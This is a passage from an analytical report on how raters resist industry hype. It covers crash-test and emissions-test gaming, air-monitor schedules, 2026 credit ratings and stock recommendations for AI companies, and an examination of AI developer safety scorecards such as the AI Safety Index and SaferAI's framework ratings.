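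The Toyota RAV4 did worst. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the passenger's side than into the driver's side, and the passenger door opened. IIHS's *Small overlap front* explains that Toyota had strengthened the driver's side in later models but had not made similar changes to the passenger's side. In some other SUVs, the two sides looked the same but performed differently.

Toyota's changes made drivers safer, and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if this let them improve more cars quickly. The rating was accurate for what IIHS had tested, but a buyer who thought it described the whole car would have been wrong about the passenger seat.

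IIHS also repeated the older test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs and found little difference between the sides. It noted that countries with right-hand-drive cars run the older test on the other side, while no other organisation was running the small-overlap test. Having several raters with slightly different tests may therefore make it harder for manufacturers to neglect something that one rater's test omits.

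In October 2017 IIHS began rating the passenger's side too, and ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating (IIHS, *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings*, 2017). IIHS (2019) later announced that it would make its side-crash test harder because the old one no longer challenged manufacturers. In *Using real-world crash data to develop new crash tests*, IIHS says that it looks for patterns in serious crashes that its current ratings miss, and then designs tests to cover them.

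Even these ratings are not completely independent of manufacturers. The RAV4's rating in the older frontal test came from a crash that Toyota conducted itself.

### Volkswagen's software and the monitoring calendar

Volkswagen went further and, from the 2009 model year, installed software in some of its diesel cars that turned the full pollution controls on only during official emissions tests. The software detected a test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, reported that Volkswagen had admitted installing the software in nearly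 half a million vehicles.

Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same false result every time. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* explains that regulators found the software only after a 2014 study by West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation cast doubt on the cars' emissions in everyday use. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told manufacturers that it would add checks designed to find such software, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015).

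People can also respond to a test's timetable. Some American air-quality monitors run every day, while others run once every three, six or 12 days on a predictable schedule (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2025). In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to find that the air around monitors that ran every sixth day was significantly worse on the days they were off.

A six-day cycle falls on different days of the week, so ordinary weekly habits should not produce this pattern. The drop in pollution on monitored days was especially clear when a city risked breaking the legal limit. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments were helping to coordinate the reductions. The monitoring schedule creates a fair comparison without researchers having to arrange one, which makes this a natural experiment.

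Whoever controls a monitor may also be able to leave out bad days. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) warn in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* that tolerance for missing data gives local governments a reason to skip measurements when they expect poor air. Their proposed test uses a government's own pollution alerts to identify the days when it expected the air to get worse.

### The design checklist

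The table lists eight features that may protect a rating from hype, along with the strongest kind of support for each in this report. "Experiment" means researchers assigned the feature at random, and "cases" means individual histories. "Argument alone" covers theories and models that nobody has tested on raters.

| Feature | Strongest support | Main evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The rated party neither chooses nor pays the rater | Experiment (part of a package) | Gujarat trial | Someone else must pay, and companies may share less private information |
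| 2. The rater uses evidence that the rated party does not control | Experiment (part of a package) | Repeat readings in Gujarat; also Wirecard, Columbia and Volkswagen | Inspections are expensive and may need the company's permission |
| 3. The rater applies absolute standards fixed in advance | Cases | Crash tests; CDO ratings that fell short of the agency's own AAA standard | Standards become outdated, and companies aim only to pass |
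| 4. Tests change or come unannounced | Natural experiment | Air-quality monitors; also crash tests and Volkswagen | Results are harder to compare from year to year |
| 5. Someone scores raters against outcomes | Experiment (part of a package) | Accuracy pay in Gujarat | Outcomes can take years, and a badly designed score makes raters too harsh |
| 6. The rater revises ratings promptly, without setting off automatic penalties | Cases | Enron | More false alarms, and less pressure on companies to improve |
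| 7. The rater can publish uninvited, and the rated party has no veto | Natural experiment (weak) | S&P's ratings after Egan-Jones began covering the same companies; also Volkswagen | Uninvited raters see less and need another source of income |
| 8. The rater publishes its uncertainty and any dissent | Argument alone | Models of raters who copy one another | Results are harder to use, and raters can hedge to avoid blame |

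The Gujarat trial removed both the plants' choice of auditor and their direct payments, so it cannot show which change mattered more. S&P's switch to charging issuers offers some support for separating raters from the companies they rate, although the switch's effect on accuracy is disputed. The Progressive Policy Institute argues that issuer-paid ratings still give a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. Even if that is true of the alternatives now available, a system that assigns raters at random and pays them from a central pool might do better.

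A rater can keep its standards fixed and still change its tests if it announces each new test in advance and applies it to everyone in the same way. For example, IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol (Version I)* (2012) specifies the speed and overlap of the crash to within small margins. Running the old test alongside the new one for a few years would also show whether the products had changed or only the test had.

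An absolute standard is especially useful in a hype cycle because a whole industry can fail it, whereas a ranking always has a winner, even if every company in it is unsafe. But a rater may publish a standard and then not apply it, as happened with the CDO ratings. A pass mark can also lead to results that barely pass, like the auditors' readings in Gujarat, so the rater should publish the measurements as well as the grade.

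**Scoring the rater.** In Gujarat, auditors earned accuracy pay for matching a second measurement, not for predicting later events. When a rating is a forecast, punishing the rater for every good rating that precedes a failure would encourage the excessive harshness that Chen and colleagues predict. The Brier score is a better method. The rater publishes a probability of failure, and the penalty is the square of the difference between that probability and the result, which is 1 for failure and 0 for survival.

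Suppose a company has a 20% chance of failing. A rater that says 20% will have an average penalty of 0.16. The average rises to about 0.18 if the rater says 5%, which is too generous, and to 0.25 if it says 50%, which is too harsh. These differences are small, so a fair comparison needs many ratings and enough time for some companies to fail. Raters should also be compared on the same companies, because a rater could lower its average penalty by choosing ones that are easy to judge.

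**Revision and penalties.** Rating triggers show that automatic penalties can make a rater reluctant to lower a rating. But the Gujarat trial suggests that ratings with no consequences would do little to change companies' behaviour, since the plants that faced the worst penalties improved the most. A sensible compromise is for a bad rating to lead to a prompt review by a regulator or lender, who then decides what to do.

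**Uninvited ratings.** Researchers could measure Volkswagen's emissions on the road because anyone can get hold of a car. A company's internal records are harder to obtain, so an uninvited rater may have to judge the company on much less evidence. Invited raters can see more, but the company can refuse to invite them again, even if it has no veto over what they publish. A rating system may therefore need both invited and uninvited raters.

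**Uncertainty and dissent.** A committee that votes five to four for a rating and one that votes nine to nothing can publish the same grade. Publishing the vote and the minority's reasons could help readers see which rating is more likely to change, and could give other raters arguments to consider rather than just a grade to copy. But readers might ignore the extra information, and a rater might exaggerate its doubts to protect itself.

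The checklist should not be turned into a score out of eight, because some features depend on others, as in the Gujarat package, and they address different problems. Random assignment and pooled fees can stop auditors from profiting by reporting things they know to be false, but they would not correct a rater who sincerely shares the public's enthusiasm. Independent evidence, fixed standards and published dissent seem more likely to help with sincere error, though none of the experiments tested them on raters caught up in a boom.

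## Credit ratings and stock recommendations for AI companies in 2026

Companies borrowed heavily in 2026 to pay for AI chips and data centres. By late June they had issued $236 billion of AI-related debt, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to Morgan Stanley figures reported by 鲍 in *IPO后又天量发债“惹毛”市场，SpaceX债券直逼“垃圾级”，跌速之快让交易员惊讶*. Rating agencies therefore had to judge an industry with hardly any past defaults to learn from. The table shows some of their ratings.

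| Borrower | Rater | Date | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beignet (a data-centre vehicle for Meta) | S&P | October 2025 | A+ |
| SpaceX | Moody's / S&P / Fitch | June 2026 | Baa1 / BBB+ / BBB |
| Oracle | S&P | Summer 2026 | BBB-, cut from BBB |
| Anthropic | KBRA | June 2026 | BB+ (junk) |
| Anthropic | AIR Platforms | October 2026 | BBB |
| OpenAI | AIR Platforms | October 2026 | BB+ (junk) |

### Anthropic and OpenAI

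In June 2026, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a smaller rival of the three large agencies, rated Anthropic BB+, one notch below investment grade. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, was about to complete a $35 billion deal to finance chips. The chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt, but about $4.4 billion of it depended on Anthropic's ability to pay. The rating stayed private until October, when the *Financial Times* obtained documents about it.

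Anthropic gave KBRA its revenue, its adjusted operating income, its annualised revenue for the first quarter and a forecast for the second, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026). It did not supply free cash flow or EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). KBRA estimated both and used a risk score instead of a full financial model. According to 许's *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, KBRA also did not see detailed terms for up to $42 billion of convertible notes that Anthropic might issue to pay for chips.

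These gaps matter because a company repays its lenders out of cash, and its costs can grow as quickly as its revenue. Anthropic's balance sheet could not fill the gaps. It showed no debt at the end of June because business partners and special-purpose vehicles (companies set up for a single deal) had done the borrowing. However, Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.5 billion, more than the $10.9 billion it had forecast.

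The junior debt paid about 8.5% when an average BB bond paid roughly 6%, so lenders seem to have been warier than the grade implied. However, junior debt in a private deal often pays more than a public bond with the same grade.

On 8 September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic's advisers, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, were lobbying the large rating agencies to rate Anthropic and OpenAI investment grade once the two companies had listed their shares, according to GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*. The banks pointed to fast revenue growth, large cash reserves and strong demand (钛媒体's *投行争相游说国际评级机构，助力Anthropic与OpenAI争取“投资级”高信用评级*). The lobbying does not show that any agency gave in. Bankers often put a client's case to an agency, and Enron lobbied for an upgrade it never got.

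GlobalCapital expected subtler pressure on rating agencies to adopt new measures that would make AI companies look better than free cash flow and debt do. Something similar happened in the dot-com boom, when investors decided that net income no longer mattered much.

In October a New York start-up called AIR Platforms published credit ratings for both companies. AIR has ten employees, and its chief executive spent 12 years at Moody's. It rated Anthropic BBB, which is investment grade, and OpenAI BB+, which is below it. According to Forbes Türkiye's *Yapay zeka destekli girişimden OpenAI ve Anthropic’e kredi notu* (2026), AIR didn't have full accounts for either company, so it started from public information, used AI to estimate what was missing and ran the results through a credit model. It put Anthropic's EBITDA at 5.4% of revenue and OpenAI's at minus 33.3%, compared with a median of 43.3%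 for seven large technology companies.

AIR's grade for Anthropic is only two notches above KBRA's, but AIR's is investment grade and KBRA's is below it. Both raters had to estimate Anthropic's profits, so neither grade is precise enough to show whether the company is investment grade.

The investment firm Blackstone had expected Anthropic to earn an investment-grade rating, but by 30 October it was telling investors to expect a junk rating, according to EconoTimes' *FT* (2026). Blackstone had agreed to provide the riskier part of a $63 billion chip financing for Anthropic.

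Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion in a record initial public offering (IPO) and began trading on 19 November. International Business Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026) reports that bond investors still expected a junk rating because the company had committed to spend about $900.9 billion on computing through 2045. An early default looks unlikely, since only $70.7 billion of that falls due within 12 months and Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before the share sale. It is uncertain whether its revenue will cover the much larger bills in later years.

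As of early December 2026, S&P, Moody's and Fitch do not appear to have published a rating for Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenAI has postponed its IPO until at least 2027.

### SpaceX

The large agencies were more generous to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which also develops AI and rents out AI chips. SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026, and all three agencies gave it investment-grade ratings on 18 June (The News International's *SpaceX reaches major financial milestone as shares tumble from record high* (2026)). The company had lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.7 billion. In the agencies' defence, the IPO had raised $86 billion, and SpaceX had more cash ($94 billion) than liabilities ($66 billion). Fitch said SpaceX's dependence on Musk was a key limit on its rating.

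Days later, SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds. Investors placed nearly $90 billion of orders, but many began selling the bonds almost immediately. The table, based on 鲍, shows how much more the bonds yielded than US government bonds within 48 hours.

| Bond | Extra yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SpaceX, 10-year | Just over 1.6 |
| SpaceX, due 2046 | 1.93 |
| SpaceX, due 2056 | 2.01 |
| Average BB-rated bond | 1.67 |

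The 10-year bond is the fairest comparison, because longer bonds usually pay more and few junk bonds run for 20 or 30 years. It was trading much like an average bond rated BB, which is three or four notches below SpaceX's ratings.

This does not prove the ratings wrong. Traders blamed buyers seeking a quick profit, and SpaceX had enlarged the sale by a quarter. But Nvidia had recently sold the same amount of debt, and the extra yield on its long bonds rose by only 0.11 to 0.12 percentage points, so investors seem to have had doubts about SpaceX in particular. One portfolio manager said investment-grade lenders were used to lending against actual cash flow, not expectations.

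In October SpaceX borrowed another $40 billion privately to buy chips. The most expensive part cost up to 8.75%, compared with 6.65% for the most expensive of its June bonds, according to *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX’s debt* (Hoffman, 2026). *SpaceX Falls 3% Despite Fitch Holding Rating After $40B GPU Lease* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Fitch did not change SpaceX's rating.

Musk said that the investment-grade rating had helped make SpaceX's $40 billion debt deal possible (MarketWatch, *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal*, 2026). If he is right, an overly generous rating could do harm long before any default by letting a company take on debt that a lower rating would have discouraged.

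### Oracle's downgrade

S&P was stricter with Oracle, an established software company that builds data centres for OpenAI. In the summer of 2026 it cut Oracle from BBB to BBB-, one notch above junk. It expected Oracle's capital spending to reach $95 billion by 2027, up from an earlier estimate of $60 billion, and the revenue to follow only years later (The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*).

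Oracle still made more than $20 billion of operating profit in its last financial year, but it also had $168 billion of debt and $260 billion of off-balance-sheet data-centre leases. 鲍 points out in *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级* that the AI developers' bankers were asking for the same grade that Oracle had just fallen to.

OpenAI accounts for about half of the $638 billion in contracts that Oracle has yet to fulfil. Oracle's rating therefore depends on the credit of a company that the large agencies do not appear to have rated publicly. If OpenAI could not pay, several of its suppliers and lenders would suffer at the same time. Agencies underestimated this kind of linked risk when they rated mortgage securities.

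### The Beignet vehicle

Meta found a way to build a data centre without putting the debt on its own balance sheet. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) describes the arrangement, which has three parts:

- Beignet Investor, a vehicle that Meta owns jointly with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, borrowed $27.3 billion to build the Hyperion data centre in Louisiana.
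- Meta rents the data centre on a short lease that it can renew.
- If Meta leaves, it must compensate the vehicle if the data centre is worth less than a guaranteed amount.

S&P, which Beignet had hired, rated the vehicle's debt A+. It also added nothing for the guarantee when calculating Meta's own debt, because an outside appraiser had valued the data centre well above the guaranteed amount.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Meta guarantees a value of $20 billion and the appraisal is $28 billion. The value could then fall by $8 billion before Meta owed anything. But Meta would be most likely to leave if demand for AI computing had collapsed, which would also make the building and its equipment worth less. If the value fell to $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion. An appraisal made during a boom is therefore a weak reason to treat the guarantee as costing Meta nothing, although S&P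 said it would monitor the gap and might change its view.

Moody's took a stricter position on 23 February 2026, warning that such deals could materially weaken the credit of the companies behind them and that it might add the hidden obligations to its own measure of their debt. By its count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had doubled their lease commitments to $969 billion in a year, and more than two-thirds of that was not yet on their balance sheets. Meta's auditor, EY, approved the accounting but called part of the judgment "especially challenging".

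Moody's published this more than four months after the deal, citing details that Meta had only just disclosed. The disagreement still gives investors a specific question to examine, which the matching ratings on mortgage securities rarely did. It could also encourage rating shopping, since a company planning a similar deal now knows which agency is more lenient.

### Recommendations on newly listed shares

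Stock analysts have been much more enthusiastic about Anthropic than bond investors have. On Anthropic's first day of trading, Needham rated the shares a "buy" with a target of $150, compared with the IPO price of $83. The average target across five "buy" ratings was about $116 (Dina, 2026, *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*). Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global began covering the company without giving a rating or a target.

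Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $81.92 by 24 November. Needham analyst Scott Berg called that price "a steal" (Chittum, *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’*, 2026). Ken Mahoney, who runs an investment firm, told investors to stay away, citing an estimate that Anthropic would need more than $600 billion of annual revenue to earn an adequate return on its commitments. Citizens, which, like Needham, recommends the shares, forecasts revenue of $137 billion for 2027 (金融界, *Citizens Bank首次覆盖Anthropic 给予跑赢大盘评级及125美元目标价*, 2026).

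By 1 December, at least 12 analysts rated Anthropic a "buy", three were neutral and none rated it a "sell" (MarketWatch, *Anthropic's stock keeps rising*, 2026). About 80% of the ratings were buys, compared with 59% of ratings for S&P 500 companies in June.

The earliest recommendations came from firms that had not helped to sell the shares, so underwriting fees cannot explain them. The analysts may have believed in the company, and they may also have wanted trading commissions.

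Analysts at the banks that underwrote SpaceX's listing published their first reports on 7 July, 25 days after the listing, and almost all recommended buying the shares, according to the Associated Press's *Wall Street banks are sky-high about SpaceX, but investors remain cautious* (2026). The shares were trading at about $152, close to their opening price. J.P. Morgan's price target was $225 and Raymond James's was $800.

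Morgan Stanley, one of the five lead underwriters, set a target of $300. It forecast revenue of $3.3 trillion in 2040 (赵, in *静默期一结束，华尔街便迫不及待唱多SpaceX*). SpaceX's revenue would have to grow by about 41% a year for 15 years to reach that level from $18.7 billion in 2025. Morgan Stanley also published a pessimistic value of $75 and an optimistic one of $600, which at least showed how uncertain the forecast was.

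Anthropic's underwriters do not appear to have published recommendations yet. If they wait 25 days, as SpaceX's did, their reports will appear around 14 December. Investors could then compare them with reports from outside firms, as Michaely and Womack did.

### Applying the design checklist

| Feature | Credit ratings of AI companies | Recommendations on AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent choice and payment | Weak: borrowers usually choose and pay the agency | Mixed: some analysts work for underwriters |
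| 2. Evidence the company does not control | Weak for KBRA, which relied on Anthropic's figures | Mixed: listed companies must publish audited accounts |
| 3. Fixed, absolute standards | Grades have long default records, but not for this industry | Weak: brokers define "buy" differently |
| 4. Changing or unannounced tests | Little sign of any | Little sign of any |
| 5. Scoring against outcomes | Possible, but may take years | Possible within months |
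| 6. Prompt revision without automatic penalties | Mixed: S&P cut Oracle, but a fall to junk can force funds to sell | Strong: analysts can revise at any time |
| 7. Uninvited opinions | Some: AIR worked without full accounts | Strong: anyone can cover a listed company |
| 8. Published uncertainty and dissent | Some: Moody's and S&P disagreed openly over leases | Some: Morgan Stanley gave a range |

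The weakest point of credit ratings is who chooses the rater. Morgan Stanley, for example, was a lead underwriter of SpaceX's shares, is helping to arrange Anthropic's chip financing, and reportedly lobbied the rating agencies on behalf of AI developers. A bank that can offer so much business is an important contact for any agency.

Anthropic's listing should improve the evidence, because a public company must report its cash flow every quarter. A rating issued now would have a much firmer basis than KBRA's did in June.

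### Whether the agencies are resisting the boom

So far the agencies look more careful in rating companies than they were in rating mortgage securities before 2008. S&P downgraded a large client because of its AI spending, and Moody's challenged a type of deal that earns banks high fees. GlobalCapital notes that the risks are also easier to see this time because so many people are discussing them publicly.

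The evidence is less reassuring for complex products. One deal on sale in September included AAA-rated debt backed by a single redeveloped data centre in Illinois. The AAA portion may have a large cushion against losses, but the deal has no other buildings to spread the risk.

SpaceX is harder to judge because its cash makes an early default unlikely, but its ratings depend on it becoming profitable before that cash runs out. The clearest test will be whether the large agencies rate Anthropic investment grade and, if they do, whether they justify the rating by expected cash flow or by shareholders' valuation of the company.

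Several AI companies defaulting close together would be much stronger evidence that their credit ratings had failed than a single default. An AI company's share price could fall, or one company rated BBB could default, without the rating having been a failure. Suppose agencies rate ten AI companies BBB. At the average default rate for that grade, 0.14% a year, the chance of two or more defaulting in the same year would be about 1 in 11,000 if the defaults were unrelated. At the 2009 rate of 0.55%, it would be about 1 in 750. If two or more did default in the same year, either the grades were too high or the agencies had underestimated how likely the companies were to default together.

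An agency would also have failed if it cut a company to junk only after lenders had refused to refinance its debt. Ratings that were too harsh would be harder to detect, because most companies rated BB survive anyway. They would become apparent only if a large group of AI companies rated junk defaulted no more often than investment-grade borrowers.

A few weeks is too short a time to test a stock recommendation against the analyst's own benchmark. Needham recommended buying Anthropic's shares on both the first day and 24 November. By 1 December the shares had recovered to about $110, which left someone who bought at the first day's opening price with a slight loss and someone who bought at the 24 November close with a 34% gain.

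A credit rating assesses only how likely a company is to repay its debt, but readers may also take a good rating as a sign that the company's AI is safe. Safety can affect repayment, and Citizens lists unexpected behaviour by AI models among the main risks to Anthropic's business. But a company could repay every bond on time while its systems harm other people. Caution can even count against a borrower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model until January. An analyst at Wedbush expected no material effect on revenue, but said longer delays could change that.

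## Safety scorecards of AI developers

Nonprofits and university researchers publish scorecards that grade how safely AI developers handle their technology. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is probably the best known, and its fourth edition appeared in July. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI.

### How the AI Safety Index works

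The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators), such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities
- current harms (9), including results on safety tests, lawsuits and military use
- safety frameworks (4), the policies in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks
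- existential safety (4), meaning plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed humans
- governance and accountability (4), including protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing (10), including disclosure, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

Most of the evidence came from company documents, research papers and news reports. The institute also sent each company a survey, and five replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Seven outside experts then volunteered as reviewers. They included computer scientists, governance researchers and the head of a youth campaign group. Each gave the companies letter grades in the domains closest to their expertise.

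The institute converted the reviewers' letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the numbers within each domain, then averaged the six domains with equal weight. The table shows the results, with winter scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Winter score | Summer score | Summer grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
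|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
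| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Reviewers grade each company against a written scale, not against the other companies. In risk assessment, for example, an A requires state-of-the-art testing with independent review, and an F means no credible assessment. Every company can therefore get a low grade, as happened in existential safety, where the best grade was a D+.

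Enthusiasm for AI also does not seem to have inflated the scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) gave Anthropic 2.64, and the company's score has stayed within 0.03 of that since, while investors' opinion of the company has risen greatly.

### Why the scores are higher than the letters

Anthropic's six domain letter grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The institute probably averages the reviewers' exact grades and rounds down only when it prints a letter. For example, a domain average of 2.6 would appear as a C+ (2.3) because it falls short of a B- (2.7).

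The overall grades follow this rule. Anthropic received a C+ for a score of 2.66, which is much closer to a B-, and xAI received an F for 0.65, which is just short of a D- (0.7).

The domain letters also fit rounding down. Each of the nine published scores is higher than the average of that company's letters, by between 0.06 for Google DeepMind and 0.31 for Z.ai. Rounding to the nearest letter could have produced a gap of at most about 0.21 for Meta and 0.25 for Z.ai, but their actual gaps are 0.27 and 0.31. Rounding down could produce a gap of up to 0.35 for Anthropic, which is enough to explain its actual gap of 0.11. Only the reviewers' averages could prove that the letters were rounded down, and the institute does not publish them.

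The scores are a better guide than the letter grades, which depend on rounding. Rounding down is reasonable, since a company must then fully reach a grade to get it, but it affects the headlines. If scores were rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI would have a C+, and Mistral would be the only company to fail. The institute's own text gives OpenAI's grade as a C+ in one place, while its table shows a C.

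### What changed after the winter edition

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03. A drop that small may be due entirely to changes in the review panel, which lost two of its eight winter reviewers and gained one. If one of the seven reviewers graded every company half a point lower than a predecessor had, every overall score would fall by about 0.07, as much as Google DeepMind's did.

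The institute kept all 35 of its winter indicators, which makes comparisons over time easier. It added two to the current-harms domain, on major safety incidents and military use, so changes in that domain's scores partly reflect the new indicators.

xAI's fall of 0.52 is too large to blame on one reviewer. Its grades dropped in four domains, and it did not answer the survey. DeepSeek's scores are harder to interpret. They went from 0.37 in summer 2025 to 1.02 in winter and back down to 0.47, and it seems unlikely that the company's conduct improved and then worsened that much within a year. Reviewers may instead have differed over how to treat missing evidence. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

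Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- during a period when the company weakened a central promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced that policy, arguing that the risk depends on what all the leading developers do. It now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on its competitors. One of the index's reviewers wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

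The higher grade may still be defensible, because reviewers found Anthropic's framework more detailed than those of the other eight companies. But it shows that a company can write a better document and get a higher grade while committing to less than before.

### What the institute takes on trust

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and, much like a credit agency, has to assume that their official reports are truthful. This matters most where a company's own answer is the main evidence. For example, Anthropic's reply to the survey is the source the grading sheet lists for the finding that the company has put most of its safety framework into practice.

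Some of the evidence comes from outside the companies. Investigative journalists uncovered several of the incidents, and researchers at Stanford and elsewhere ran safety tests on the models. But even test results need checking. The sheets list an average of 0.87 out of 1 for Google's model on one set of five Stanford tests, but that average omits a zero on a test of social bias. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70. It may be due to a technical fault, but the sheets contain no explanation.

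Reviewers also treated good test results cautiously. Alibaba's model had the highest average on the same tests, 0.98, but the company still received a D- overall. One reviewer called passing such tests "basic functionality".

### Hidden weights and hidden grades

The institute lets reviewers weight the indicators within a domain by how important they consider them. This is sensible when one serious fault should outweigh several minor strengths, but two reviewers who agree on every fact can still give different grades. Suppose a company's whistleblowing policy deserves an A and its record of following that policy deserves an F. A reviewer who gives the policy three-quarters of the weight would award a B, while one who gives the record three-quarters would award a D.

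Readers cannot see such disagreements because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. This may help reviewers be frank about powerful companies, but the institute could still publish how many reviewers gave each grade without naming them.

The choice of companies also has a drawback. The institute selected them partly by how their models ranked for capability on Arena, a public leaderboard, on 11 April 2026. It also considered whether companies were still investing in advanced models and made sure to include North America, Europe and Asia. These criteria keep attention on the companies whose models could do the most damage, but a developer that stopped building more powerful models for safety reasons could eventually drop out of the index instead of rising to the top.

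### Credit for supporting the institute

Two of the ten information-sharing indicators concern the institute's own projects. They record whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

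The index's definition of the second indicator describes an open letter backed by a broad coalition but does not mention that the institute organised it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the institute's role at the time. The institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), confirms this and lists Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, among the signatories.

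The institute includes the statement because it considers an endorsement a public commitment to restraint. But a company could oppose such a ban and still handle its own systems carefully, or sign the statement and handle them badly, so counting endorsements in the rating mixes a company's policy opinions with its conduct.

The effect on the scores is probably small. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, these two would make up one-thirtieth of the overall score, and moving from an F to an A on both would add about 0.13. That could not change the order of the top four companies, but it could easily decide fifth place, where Z.ai leads Alibaba by 0.01. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, as Cumming (2025) pointed out in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, whereas Alibaba did neither.

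### Could the reviewers be too harsh?

The institute has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and several reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Enthusiasm for AI is therefore unlikely to inflate the grades. They are more likely to be too low, because reviewers who expect disaster may find almost any safety plan inadequate. Nobody can yet check their standard for existential safety against results, because no company has built the kind of system it covers.

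Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the index penalises developers of open models. Customers can download Mistral's models and add whatever safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine the models. The objection has some merit, because one indicator measures whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards through further training, and stopping them is much harder once they have the model.

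However, open models do not explain most of Mistral's grades, because the company also failed to take steps that publishing a model's files does not prevent. It pledged in 2024 to publish a safety framework but had not done so when the institute finished collecting evidence. It also had no public programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws in its models, and it did not answer the survey.

### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

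Other scorecards are narrower but give more explanation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated only the text of 12 companies' safety frameworks. They worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in AI risk management, and adapted their 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for firm promises than for phrases such as "we may consider".

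Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low against a deliberately ambitious standard. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Their method makes mistakes easier to find than the institute's does. They published a score, their reasoning and suggested improvements for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, with quotations from the frameworks. A company that disputes a score can point to the sentence it thinks the researchers misread. Several researchers also reviewed the scores for consistency.

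But a framework only records what a company promises to do. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, yet released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether a company described a process without judging how good the process was, so a company could earn credit for setting a danger threshold that was far too high.

SaferAI also had a conflict of interest, which the study discloses. It had helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and G42 came third with 24%. Someone with no connection to G42 should have scored the framework, although SaferAI's advice may simply have made it better.

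The Anthropic score is also out of date. It applies to a policy from May 2025, which still included the promise to pause.

### Scoring promises to the White House

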